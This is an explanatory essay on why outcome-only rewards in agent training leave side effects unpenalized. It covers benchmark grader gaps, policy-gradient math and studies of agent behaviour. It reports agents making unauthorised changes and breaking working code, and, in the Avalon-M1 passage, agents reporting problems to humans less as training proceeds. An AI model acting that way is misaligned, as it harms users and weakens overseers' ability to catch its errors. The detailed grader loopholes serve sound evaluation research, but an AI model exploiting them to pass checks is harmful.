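# Why sparse outcome rewards leave unnoticed side effects of agent actions unpenalized

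## The argument and the ideas it needs

Developers often train AI agents with a reward that depends only on whether a task succeeded. An agent here is an AI system, usually a language model, that completes a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as editing files, running commands or sending emails. AI safety researchers have long worried that such agents will damage things nobody asked them to touch. A common explanation is that the damage never lowered their reward in training, so they never learned to watch for it. This explanation combines several claims, some much more certain than others.

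Suppose a coding agent must make a failing test pass by changing a setting in a configuration file that other programs on the system also read. The agent can first find those programs and check what they rely on, which takes a command or two, or it can change the setting at once. The test passes either way. Say the agent changes the setting at once and breaks a neighbouring program that relied on the old one. When the agent finishes, a scoring program runs the test and awards full marks because the test passes. It never runs the neighbouring program, so the breakage doesn't lower the agent's score.

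A *run* is one complete attempt at the task, from the first action to the last. The scoring program, or *grader*, gives an *outcome reward*, a score computed from the result of the run and not from the steps that led there. The reward is *sparse*, meaning that it comes rarely, in this case once. Breaking the other program is a *side effect*, a change the agent makes to the world that was not part of the task. The *hazard* is the feature of the situation that makes a harmful side effect possible, in this case that other programs share the file. A *check* is any action or piece of reasoning by which an agent looks for a hazard before acting, such as searching for those programs.

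Real coding agents produce breakage of this kind. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's change passed the tests at the time, but 8 of 10 tests later failed because of undefined names in code unrelated to the task at hand. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) followed ten models through long chains of requests on the same code, and for nine of them the most common new failure was breaking something that already worked. Language models assigned the causes, so the ranking is only indicative. In most of the places where an older test broke, the agent had broken behaviour that it had implemented itself in a conversation it could no longer access, and it had never seen the tests. These findings don't show that training caused the carelessness, which is what the argument is meant to establish.

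### How a reward changes a model

A language model assigns probabilities to many next actions and picks among them partly by chance, so ten runs at the configuration task will differ, some with the search and some without. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each run. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set those probabilities, to make the actions in better-scoring runs a little more likely and those in worse-scoring runs a little less likely. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) sampled 16 answers to each question and compared each answer's reward with the group average. Because the score comes with no explanation, training also reinforces behavior that scored well for a silly reason.

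*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which earlier actions were responsible for a reward, and long agent runs make it hard. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit-assignment methods, puts typical agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one software-engineering set-up where runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The simplest methods give every token in a run the same credit, so in a failed run, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. The reverse happens in the configuration example, where the test passes and the hasty edit gets the same credit as the good diagnosis before it.

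Laboratories still have decent reasons to train this way. The main alternative is a learned judge, a second model trained to predict what people would approve of. DeepSeek-AI kept learned judges out of its reasoning tasks because models learned to exploit them during large-scale training. Retraining the judges also takes a lot of computing. A program that compares a maths answer with the known solution, or runs code against prepared test cases, needs little computing and is much harder to fool. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, Verma (2026) says that training against a learned judge teaches taste, while training against a program teaches judgment. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the current wave of this training began with OpenAI's o1, which was trained on maths and coding problems with verifiable answers, and laboratories have since widened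 the range of tasks. Epoch AI cites a press report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments.

Almost no finished model has had only this training, though. DeepSeek-R1 went through a later stage that used learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness on general requests and kept rule-based scoring for maths, code and logic. The harmlessness reward was based on 106,000 responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

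### The vase, 2016

Concern about side effects predates language-model agents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed "avoiding negative side effects" first among five research problems. In their example, a robot must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If only moving the box earns reward, the robot will probably knock the vase over. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but listing everything in the room that the robot could damage may not be feasible. The designer wanted the robot to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment" but specified only "perform task X". Amodei and colleagues considered general remedies, such as a penalty on any change to the environment, and found problems with the simple versions. A robot penalized for every change from the room's initial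 state will also try to stop other people from changing anything. Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

Researchers then built small simulated worlds where agents could make irreversible mistakes, and tried methods that treat the stated reward as an incomplete guide to what the designer wants. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) covers both and reports that the methods had some success. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) surveyed the field in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* and attributed the side effects to agents' incomplete models of the world. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that the concern has since gone by several names, and recent work on office agents calls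 it collateral damage.

In the 2016 example, the robot knocks over the vase because that route is quicker, and it may see the vase clearly. Its objective gives the vase no weight, so even a tiny advantage is enough to decide the choice. The configuration file example is different because the newer argument is about what the agent learns to look for. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* describes side effects as things an AI does "by accident or indifference", which are two different faults.

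### The argument in four steps

Laid out in order, the argument goes like this.

1. The grader scores only the task. In the example it runs one test and nothing else.
2. The hazard does not alter the score. A run that breaks the neighbouring program passes exactly as a run that spares it does.
3. So no training update favours noticing the hazard. Runs that include the search score no better, on average, than runs that skip it.
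4. So the trained agent does not notice the hazard.

An action or side effect is *score-neutral* if it leaves the probability of reward unchanged. Both the breakage and the check are score-neutral, according to steps 2 and 3. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, make much the same case for agents that place phone calls on a customer's behalf. They call rules such as "do not ring outside business hours" outcome-neutral, and a reward that depends only on whether the billing dispute was resolved cannot express them. They add that breaking such rules often raises the apparent success rate. Where that happens, the rule is no longer neutral and training favours the violation, as it did with the vase.

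In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) proves an exact counterpart of step 3. He builds a small simulated world in which a network can do its own task for reward or bring water to thirsty people. If two such worlds share everything the learner's inputs and reward depend on, and differ only in which outcomes count as harm to the people, training produces networks with identical parameters. The proof takes one line because the harm labels never enter the calculation. He also inverted every harm label in the simulation and got an identical training history.

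This is solid, but the theorem shows only that the learner is indifferent to what counts as harm, not how much harm it does. Balogh's network missed requests for water at a rate of 0.354 per time step, yet it poisoned almost nobody because it rarely handed anyone a glass. He says explicitly that the result does not show that a large language model's knowledge about care has no effect. This matters for step 4 because a language model starts reinforcement learning with a great deal of knowledge from human text, including some about shared configuration files and the problems that editing them can cause. To get from "no update favours noticing" to "the agent does not notice", the argument must also assume either that the agent had no habit of noticing to begin with or that training erodes it.

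A related argument concerns the agent's motives rather than its attention. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, an Alignment Forum post, argues that in most versions of model-based reinforcement learning (where the system plans with a learned model of its surroundings), a part of the reward function that has not yet been triggered has no influence on what the AI currently wants. People disagree about whether agents trained by reward want the reward or only have the habits it trained into them, but steps 1 to 3 hold on either view.

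### Unnoticed by whom?

The jump to step 4 is easy to miss because "unnoticed" has two meanings. Damage is unnoticed by the grader if it doesn't change the score, which anyone can check by reading the grader's code. It is unnoticed by the agent if the agent never thinks of the hazard during the run, and checking that requires looking at the agent's reasoning and actions. The argument is that if damage doesn't affect the score in training, the agent will fail to notice it afterwards.

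An agent can foresee a side effect that the grader misses. For example, it might list the programs that read the configuration file, write in its reasoning that one of them will break, and make the edit anyway. This fault is *disregard*, in which the agent represents the hazard but acts in spite of it. The argument predicts *inattention*, in which the agent has the knowledge it needs but fails to bring the hazard to mind.

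*Avalon-M1* (2026), a study of agents trained together on collective rewards, found something close to this split. At different points in training, the researchers put the agents into scenarios such as an unsafe product launch or a planned cyberattack on the evaluation itself. The agents continued to recognise what was wrong, but in two of three oversight scenarios they reported it to humans less and less as training proceeded. One hypothesis in the study is that training never rewarded reporting to anyone outside the group, though the researchers say their experiments do not isolate the cause. If it is right, the unrewarded action faded while the awareness mostly stayed, which would count against step 4 as stated. Some of the thinking may fade late in training as well, since by training step 200 only 70% of the cyberattack runs contained an agent that even considered alerting the evaluations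 team.

Agents' tests provide evidence that looks more like inattention. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that agents test what a function should do but rarely test what it should leave unchanged. We would expect this habit if the argument is right, but agents could as easily have picked it up from human programmers' tests, and the benchmark cannot show which explanation is correct.

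### Sparse and blind

Steps 1 and 2 require the reward to be *blind* to the side effect, meaning that the reward is the same whether or not the side effect happened. The usual name for the cause, "sparse outcome reward", is misleading because sparseness is about how often a reward arrives. In the configuration example, the reward can be sparse or frequent, and either kind can be blind or not blind to the side effect.

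| | Blind to the neighbouring program | Counts the neighbouring program |
|---|---|---|
| **One score at the end** | Run the failing test | Run the failing test and the neighbour's tests |
| **A score at every step** | Points for each step towards passing the test | The same points, minus a penalty for editing the shared file without a check |

Single final scores that count damage already exist, at least in evaluation. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program then replayed each run's changes and checked separately whether the goal was met and whether the user had authorised every change. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. Excluding ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked before acting, the figure was 4.1%. A grader that checked only the goal would have passed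 all the runs that met it, including those with unauthorised changes. A developer could include the authorisation check in the reward and still give one number per run. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a yes-or-no outcome label that depends on whether a reasonable user, looking at the end state, would consider the task done. The paper's example of a side effect is a warranty bought for a user who wanted only the product, and a judge applying this standard can take that purchase into account.

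Frequent rewards can miss the damage completely. *VeriGate* (2026) describes process rewards, which score each intermediate reasoning step and so offer a denser signal than one score per run. If those scores track only progress towards a passing test, the hasty edit is rewarded immediately and the harm to the neighbouring program still doesn't affect the score. In Li and Shi's design, credit for verified progress helps an agent learn the task from fewer runs, while a separate penalty on particular bad actions teaches it the rules that the outcome does not reflect.

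Sparse rewards cause a separate problem, mostly when the grader can detect side effects. If the grader in the example also ran the neighbour's tests, the agent would lose marks for the breakage, but only in a single score at the end of a run of perhaps 64 turns, and that score wouldn't show which edit caused it.

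## What outcome graders leave unchecked

Step 1 of the argument is a claim about grading programs, so anyone can test it by checking whether a grader passes a run that completes the task but also changes something nobody asked for. Few people have tried this on agent graders. Most audits look for runs that get credit without completing the task.

### Postcondition and frame condition

Software engineers split correctness into two requirements. The *postcondition* is what the task asked for, which in the configuration example is that the failing test now passes. The *frame condition* is that everything the task did not ask to change stays as it was, including the neighbouring program's ability to run.

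The second name goes back to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They wanted a machine to reason in formal logic about the results of actions. To prove that one person could phone another, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number in the phone book. With *n* possible actions and *m* facts that might change, they might have to write down *n* × *m* such assumptions, nearly all so obvious that no one would think to state them.

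People who write graders have the same problem. The requested changes usually affect a handful of records, while the frame condition covers the rest of the database. Most real tasks also change something beyond what was requested. A payment request also creates a notification, and saving a record updates its timestamp. The grader's author therefore can't just write "nothing else changes" and must list either the changes to forbid or the extra changes to allow. Either list can be incomplete.

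In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) checked the tools in four agent benchmarks against written contracts, which included clauses about what each tool must leave alone. To see what their checker could miss, they also planted artificial faults in a small toy domain, though this is a weak guide to real tools. In 229 cases a fault changed how a tool behaved, and the checker missed 225 of them. The most common cause, accounting for 119 of the misses, was that no clause covered the change. Most of the other misses occurred because the test inputs never exposed the fault.

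### Planting side effects in correct runs

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested the frame condition on two benchmarks also used for training. In AppWorld, an agent uses program calls to operate simulated everyday apps for payments, music and messages. In WorkArena, an agent fills in forms and places orders in a browser on ServiceNow, a business software platform.

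Abrich's method comes from mutation testing, where programmers insert a fault into a program to see whether its tests detect it. He started from each benchmark's reference solution and made one edit by hand. Some edits left out work or changed a requested value, and others added a change that nobody had requested. The edited run then went through the benchmark's normal actions. Before grading, a separate *end-state check* read the stored data to see whether the edit had the intended effect. He counted a *false positive* only if the grader passed the run and this check confirmed the wrong effect. Without the check he would have overcounted, because many repeated actions do nothing. For instance, liking a song a second time added no write that the check could count.

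One AppWorld task asks the agent to send payment requests to coworkers who have not paid their share of a work dinner. The reference solution sends three. Abrich's edit repeated the last one, so one coworker received two requests for the same money and an extra notification, and the run still passed the tests. The tests check which tables changed and that the run left existing requests unchanged. But they match new requests to the expected shares by receiver, so two requests to the same person collapse into one entry, and no test counts the requests. AppWorld has three variants of this task, with different diners and amounts, and the duplicate passed in all three.

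The same thing happened with a task in which the agent adds songs to a queue. Its tests compare the songs as a set, which ignores duplicates, so they pass even if the agent adds a song more than once. That task also has three variants, which brings the confirmed false positives to 6.

Abrich repeated the last write in 48 tasks, and the tests passed 39 of those runs. In 33 of the 39, the repeat added no write that his check could count, so he left them unconfirmed. In the remaining 15 of the 48 runs, the repeat did add a write, and the tests passed 6 and rejected 9. A rate of 6 in 48 therefore understates how often the tests missed an added write. Even the 15 runs are weaker evidence than they appear, because variants of a task nearly always get the same verdict. In effect, the tests missed the added write in two of five task templates.

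WorkArena includes a check for side effects. A script in the web page monitors the fields that the task doesn't mention and sets a flag if one of them changes. The grader gives zero if it finds the flag. But the flag is stored in the page, so it is lost when submitting the form loads a new page. Abrich scheduled 84 pairs of runs, each with one correct run and one that filled in an extra field, and called the grader once after submission. In the 36 pairs that gave a usable comparison, the grader passed every run with an extra field. The other 48 were unusable because either WorkArena had assigned a fresh serial number to each hardware record or the extra field was hidden or locked.

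The software that normally runs WorkArena grades after every step an agent takes, so Abrich also tried grading after every field entry. This caught the extra field in all 12 runs that filled it first and in all 4 that filled a drop-down menu last. But the 8 runs that filled a text field or a link to another record last still got full reward. Abrich thinks this happened because a browser reports a change to a text box only when the cursor leaves it, and in those runs the cursor left on the click that submitted the form, just before the new page wiped the flag. In a further test, a modified grader that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

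| Planted error | Graded runs | Rejected | Passed, no wrong effect confirmed | Passed, wrong effect confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld: missing or wrong work | 168 | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| AppWorld: last write repeated | 48 | 9 | 33 | 6 |
| WorkArena: missing or wrong work | 93 | 84 | 9 | 0 |
| WorkArena: extra field, graded once after submission | 36 | 0 | 0 | 36 |

Neither grader wrongly accepted any of the control runs, in which work was missing or wrong. WorkArena's grader passed 9 of them, but in those the form's default value happened to be the requested one, so the saved record was correct. Abrich also gave graders 118 runs that correctly completed a slightly different task, such as one with another amount or recipient, and they rejected all of them. This evidence suggests that both graders check the postcondition strictly but the frame condition inconsistently. Abrich acknowledges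 that some of this contrast reflects where he looked, because he wrote the edits after reading the graders' source code.

An audit that checks only whether the agent did the task won't find these gaps. In *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, Gao and Zhou compared a sample of AppWorld runs with the stored evidence and found that the reported success rate of 73.3% matched that evidence exactly. Abrich's finding is compatible with this, since an agent that makes a duplicate request has still done the task. Abrich also cites a user's report, based on reading WorkArena's source code, that the grader for a record-deletion task would accept a run in which the agent also deleted unrelated records.

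Code graders can leave much more than side effects unchecked. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an agent that passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of a set of real software issues. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and found none fit to merge as it stood. They estimated that repairing one would take a person 42 minutes on average.

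### What the duplicate earns in training

A gap in a benchmark's tests matters more when those tests also set the reward. Abrich identified three published training methods that each report training on 90 AppWorld tasks: CANOPY, Entropy-Preserving RL and ProCredit. The released training set has 90 tasks, including all three variants of the work-dinner task.

CANOPY gives a reward of 1 when every test passes. Entropy-Preserving RL gives the fraction of tests that pass. ProCredit adds a bonus for progress, measured by how many initially failing tests now pass. All three calculate the reward only from the test verdicts. In the work-dinner task, a correct run and a run with the duplicate both pass all four tests, so each method gives both runs its maximum reward, though ProCredit could divide that reward differently among the turns of a run. This follows from the formulas, so Abrich didn't have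 to train anything to show it.

This is a real example of step 2 of the argument. The duplicate doesn't change the score, so the reward would neither discourage nor encourage sending duplicates. However, only 3 of the 90 tasks are work-dinner variants. Abrich also audited a template from the same training set about compressing a directory, and that one does reject a repeated write. An agent that often repeated its writes would lose reward there.

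It also matters whether agents ever create duplicate payment requests. AppWorld released runs from 2024 agents, and 249 of these runs created a payment request. In 29 of them the agent made the same call twice, perhaps as a retry, and in 6 the database then contained two identical requests. All 29 runs failed, 20 of them only on checks unrelated to the number of requests. None of the 89 runs that passed contained a repeat, so these runs show no undeserved pass involving a repeated request. This evidence is limited because the agents are old and the runs don't include the two templates with the gap.

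Abrich did find one case where an agent made an unrequested change on its own and got full marks. He had 13 passing runs on the tasks with the gap, from more recent agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. In one run, the agent added the songs to the queue and also started playing music. The side effect is trivial, but both the original tests and Abrich's repaired tests accepted it.

The audit shows that these gaps exist but gives very little evidence of how common they are. Abrich chose the edits by hand, and the only unrequested change he tried in AppWorld was repeating the last call. He covered 8 of the 30 templates in the training set. He trained no agent, so it is unknown whether training would affect how often duplicates occur, or in which direction. He also runs a company that develops automation software, including tools that check whether an action had its intended effect,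 so he has an interest in finding that existing checks fall short. However, he has published the code and evidence, and he withdrew nine earlier results after finding a bug in his test program.

### Comparing the whole end state

Abrich repaired the AppWorld gap by adding one test per template that counts the new records. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. But like a penalty for breaking the vase, this repair requires somebody to think of each side effect in advance. A more general repair is to compare the entire final database with its expected state.

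Tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for shops and airlines, compares the database after the agent's run with a goal state. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) says that tau-bench checks only the target state and would miss an unrelated change, but Abrich presents it as a model for whole-state comparison. Tau-bench's public code supports Abrich's description, because it replays the reference actions on a fresh copy of the data and compares the two databases as a whole.

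Pysklo and colleagues built their own benchmark around the frame condition. Agent-Diff has 224 tasks on working copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The grader takes a snapshot of every table before the run (*S*₀) and another after it (*S*₁), and computes three sets of changes:

- added records, which are in *S*₁ but not in *S*₀;
- deleted records, which are in *S*₀ but not in *S*₁;
- modified records, which have the same identifier in both but different contents.

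Each task comes with a list of expected changes, including how many records of each kind should change, and a list of fields to ignore. A run fails if an expected change is missing or if the snapshots show any other difference outside the ignored fields. In one task, there are two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, and the agent must delete the misfiled one. An agent that also deleted some other file would fail, even though nobody had written a rule about that file. A run that created a duplicate payment request would fail too, because the number of changed records would be wrong.

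*Mutation Testing of Task-Scoped State Oracles in Software-Agent Benchmarks* (Sun, 2026) tested the official graders of τ²-Bench (a successor to tau-bench), ToolSandbox and AppWorld. According to Abrich, Sun took valid final states from these benchmarks, altered the stored data directly, and ran the graders again. The graders rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations. The 110 included other kinds of damage besides side effects, and all ten misses were collateral changes in ToolSandbox. The AppWorld sample had no collateral changes, so Sun's result doesn't conflict with Abrich's finding about duplicates. In both studies, the damage that graders missed was outside the task.

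So step 1 doesn't hold for every grader. Some compare the whole database, some check only part of the frame condition, and some check only whether the task was done. Why isn't comparing the whole database standard?

Outcome graders leave some fields unchecked partly because those fields differ between equally good runs. Agent-Diff's grader has to ignore fields such as the time of the last update, or every run would fail. But it then also misses any damage to those fields. WorkArena's serial numbers, which spoiled 27 of Abrich's comparisons, are another form of the same problem.

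Many tasks also have several good end states. A spreadsheet can list the same records in a different order, and a meeting can go into any free slot. A grader that accepts only one of these end states fails correct work, which in training teaches the agent to avoid a good solution. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Bhat, Vaghasiya and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic verdicts with expert reviews on 496 tasks from four families of tool-use benchmarks, including τ²-Bench, and found disagreements on 92 of them (18.5%). Brittle state matching was one of several causes.

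Building the environment also takes work. In describing its ThinkingBox benchmark, Microsoft says that grading by final state requires control over the starting state and anything that can change it. That rules out live services, so developers must build a simulated copy of each one. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues at PayPal consider such copies burdensome enough to look for a substitute. The grading program can also cause side effects. According to *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), an audit of tau-bench, a grader that replays a reference solution on a live database can return the right verdict and still leave the data in a state that no other program is designed to handle.

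The hardest effects to catch are those missing from the recorded state. Pysklo and colleagues treat notifications as irrelevant to grading because the agent never sees them. But in Abrich's example, most of the harm to the coworker is a second demand for the same money. The configuration file is an even clearer example. If the agent changes a setting as the task asks, comparing all the files before and after shows only the requested change. The damage lies in what the neighbouring program will do the next time it runs, so the grader would have to run that program to catch it.

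### Model judges

A language model that reads the whole run could in principle spot damage that nobody listed. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works. People wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one on a computer. Matching a recording with its own instruction gives a correct run, and swapping the two instructions gives a faulty one. Reviewers sorted the faulty runs into three types, and 232 were "bad side effects", where the person achieved the stated goal but also did something unrequested that created cost, risk or cleanup. Claude Opus 4.7 judged one of these runs successful even though the person had posted to an all-staff Slack channel, which was not part of the swapped instruction.

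GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's Codex tool, was the best judge of side effects, correctly labelling 24.1% of the 232 runs. The other nine judges correctly labelled between 0 and 12.1%. GPT-5.5 did far better on the other types of fault, correctly labelling 77.7% of runs that missed the main goal and 72.9% of those with misread instructions.

The 24.1% counts only cases where a judge rejected the run and also named the fault as a side effect, but a training reward needs only the rejection. On the harder part of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 rejected 90% of 301 faulty runs, so it wrongly accepted about 30. Even if all 30 were among that part's 107 side-effect runs, GPT-5.5 still rejected at least 77 of the 107, or 72%. It was evidently much better at detecting that a run was faulty than at identifying the fault. For Claude Opus 4.7, which accepted more faulty runs, the same calculation gives a minimum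 rejection rate of only about 31%.

These numbers may not carry over to training, because the faulty runs are competent human recordings of a different request, and an agent's accidents may look nothing like them. GPT-5.5 also accepted only 71.8% of the correct runs on the harder part, so an agent trained on its verdicts would often go unrewarded for good work. It read about 514,000 tokens per run on average, which cost about 40 cents, while a program that counts payment requests costs almost nothing to run. Developers can't save much by showing the judge less. When Lù and colleagues gave a judge only the instruction and the final screenshot, its accuracy was 49.1%, about what it would get by guessing.

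## What a training update does to an action that cannot change the score

Step 3 of the argument is that if a grader misses a side effect, no training update will favour the check that would have prevented it. School mathematics is enough to test this claim. It holds on average if checking doesn't lower the score, but people often state it misleadingly, and even a small reduction in the score from checking changes the result.

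### The update rule

Researchers call a model's rule for choosing actions its *policy*, written π. In a situation *s*, the policy gives each possible action *a* a probability π(*a* | *s*). *Policy gradient* methods run the model many times and then move its parameters in this direction:

average over runs of Σ (*R* − *b*) × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)

The sum covers every action in a run. The last factor, ∇ log π(*a* | *s*), is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. *R* is the run's reward, and *b* is a *baseline*, such as the average reward of comparable runs. *R* − *b* is called the *advantage*. The update makes the run's actions more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

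*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives this rule for language models that get a single reward at the end of a run. Because there is only one reward, every token in the run gets the same credit.

### One choice with two options

A real agent has billions of parameters, but one is enough to show what happens to a check. Suppose the agent in the configuration example makes a single choice: it either searches for other programs that read the file or skips the search. It searches with probability

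*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

where θ, the *logit*, is the number that training adjusts. A logit of 0 gives *p* = 0.5, a logit of 3 gives about 0.95, and a logit of −3 gives about 0.05. Let *S*_check be the share of runs that pass the test after a search, and *S*_skip the share that pass without one.

The average update has two parts:

- With probability *p* the agent searches. The slope of log *p* with respect to θ is 1 − *p*, and the average advantage is *S*_check − *b*. This contributes *p*(1 − *p*)(*S*_check − *b*).
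- With probability 1 − *p* it skips the search. The slope of log(1 − *p*) is −*p*, and the average advantage is *S*_skip − *b*. This contributes −*p*(1 − *p*)(*S*_skip − *b*).

Adding them gives the expected gradient:

***p*(1 − *p*)(*S*_check − *S*_skip)**

The baseline cancels out of the average update, so it affects only how noisy the updates are. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and shrinks towards zero when the agent nearly always or nearly never searches. The sign of the average update depends only on the difference between the two success rates.

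This formula has no term for harm to the neighbouring program. If the test passes equally often with and without the search, the expected update is zero. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) gives a version for any number of actions, in which the expected update to the logits is zero exactly when all the actions the model still uses have the same reward.

### A group of eight runs

Training programs can't compute this average exactly, so they estimate it from a sample of runs. A common method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), runs the model several times on the same task and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. DeepSeek-R1's training used GRPO with groups of 16 answers.

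A group might have eight runs, four with the search and four without, where each run gets a reward of 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails. If six runs pass, the average reward is 0.75, so each passing run has an advantage of +0.25 and each failing run has −0.75. The advantages in a group always add up to zero. From this, *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) derives the rule that the logit of a choice moves by the summed advantages of the runs that made it, divided by the size of the group.

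| Passes among 4 runs with the search | Passes among 4 runs without | Summed advantages of the runs with the search | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 × 0.25 − 1 × 0.75 = 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.75 = −1 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 × 0.25 = +1 | +0.125 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the advantages cancel. In the second, an update with a step size of 1 reduces how often the agent searches from 50% of runs to about 47%. This drop can happen by chance. If every run has a 75% chance of passing whether or not the agent searches, about one in 15 of the groups with four runs of each kind will look like the second row. Just as many will look like the third, which increases searching by the same amount, so the average change is zero even though individual updates can change how often the agent searches.

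In the last row all eight runs pass, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This is true even if all eight runs broke the neighbouring program, or if the four runs that included the search left it working and the other four broke it.

Groups in which every run passes become common as a model improves. At a pass rate of 75%, about 10% of groups of eight are all passes, and at 95% about 66% are. According to *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026), their growing share leaves each update with fewer runs to learn from and makes the updates noisier. Li and Shi note that some training programs discard all-pass groups. Once an agent almost always passes, an outcome reward does little more to strengthen or weaken its habit of checking.

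### Successful runs reinforce checks too

A passing run makes everything in it more likely. If the agent searched for other programs before it edited the file, the update reinforces the search by the same amount as it would have reinforced a hasty edit made without searching. The common claims that outcome rewards "never reward" checking, or that they "reward carelessness", are therefore not quite right.

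In the first row of the table, three passing runs each push the search up by 0.25, and one failing run pushes it down by 0.75. The edit without a search gets exactly the same pushes. Individual passing runs therefore reinforce checks, but checks gain no net advantage over skipping them.

Under a neutral reward, training does not make checking fade on average. It would fade steadily if every successful run were a run without a check. But when the check cannot change the score, training does not systematically push a model that starts out checking in 90% of runs to stop, or one that starts at 2% to check more. Checks can also appear in highly rewarded runs without having affected the reward, so a developer can't learn much from seeing them there. Comparing runs with and without the check on the same task is more useful.

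### Drift between equally good options

The probability *p* of the action can drift even though the average update is zero. If the agent starts at *p* = 0.5, passes 75% of the time and trains on one group of eight per update, the typical random change in θ is about 0.07 per update. Random steps accumulate with the square root of their number, so after 100 updates θ will typically have moved by about 0.7 in either direction. In roughly two thirds of such training runs, *p* would end up between 0.33 and 0.67, and in the rest it would fall outside that range. The steps get smaller as *p* nears 0 or 1, so an agent that has drifted there tends to stay for a long time.

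In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) call this *neutral drift*, by analogy with genes that spread or disappear by luck. In their analysis, GRPO preserves the proportions among a model's correct solutions on average, but sampling noise shifts them randomly until a few solutions dominate.

The noise here comes from runs that fail for reasons unrelated to the search. *Follow the Winners* (2026), which compares GRPO with a method that imitates its own best past runs, found that when options earn tied rewards, GRPO's advantages vanish and its policy doesn't change, while the imitation method keeps oscillating between the options.

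Neutral drift alone doesn't explain careless agents well, because it is as likely to strengthen a habit of checking as to weaken it. But the chances are exactly equal only when the agent has just two options. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) show in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that with more options, if two are equally good, the one the agent already chooses more often tends to become even more likely.

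Suppose the agent edits immediately with probability 0.6, searches first with probability 0.2, and takes some wrong approach with probability 0.2. The first two always pass the test and the third always fails. The average reward is 0.8, so both passing options have an advantage of 0.2. But the agent makes the immediate edit three times as often as it searches, so on average the edit's logit rises by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, while the search's rises by only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The failing option's logit falls by 0.16. After one expected update with step size 1, the probabilities are about 0.641, 0.197 and 0.162. The search has become slightly less likely even though it never fails, because the immediate edit gained more probability than the failing option lost.

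Lochab and colleagues' result seems to contradict Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, who find that the ratio between the probabilities of two correct solutions stays the same on average. The two papers model the update differently. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's equations, each logit moves by its advantage alone, while Lochab and colleagues multiply the advantage by how often the model samples the option, as the plain policy gradient does. Neither set of equations describes a large network exactly, because in a large network the same parameters affect many choices at once.

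Rare checks have a further problem, because a small group of runs often contains none. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how often a group changes the model without containing any example of a given rare but successful behaviour. Suppose the agent searches in 5% of runs and passes 80% of the time either way, so that 4% of runs both search and pass. The formula then gives 61% for groups of eight. It gives only 30% for groups of two, because many pairs get identical rewards and change nothing, and 7% for groups of 64, because most of them include a successful search. In the paper's simulations, groups of intermediate size also concentrated the model most strongly on a few correct options.

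Experiments have shown this narrowing. D'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built problems with several valid solutions, such as colouring the points of a graph, and a program that identifies which solution a model gave. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on five kinds of problem, using three versions of outcome-based training. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, two correct answers to the same problem were less likely to differ after training than before. On the Python problems, the model could solve 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after one version of the training. The reward treated all correct solutions alike, so it can't have directly favoured the ones that became more common.

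D'Aliberti and colleagues studied different solutions to puzzles, not safety checks, so this evidence is indirect. If checks behave the same way, training would tend to amplify whatever the agent mostly did at the start, and that habit would matter more than the reward. An agent that usually searched before editing would come to do it almost always, and one that rarely searched would almost stop.

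### When checking has a small cost

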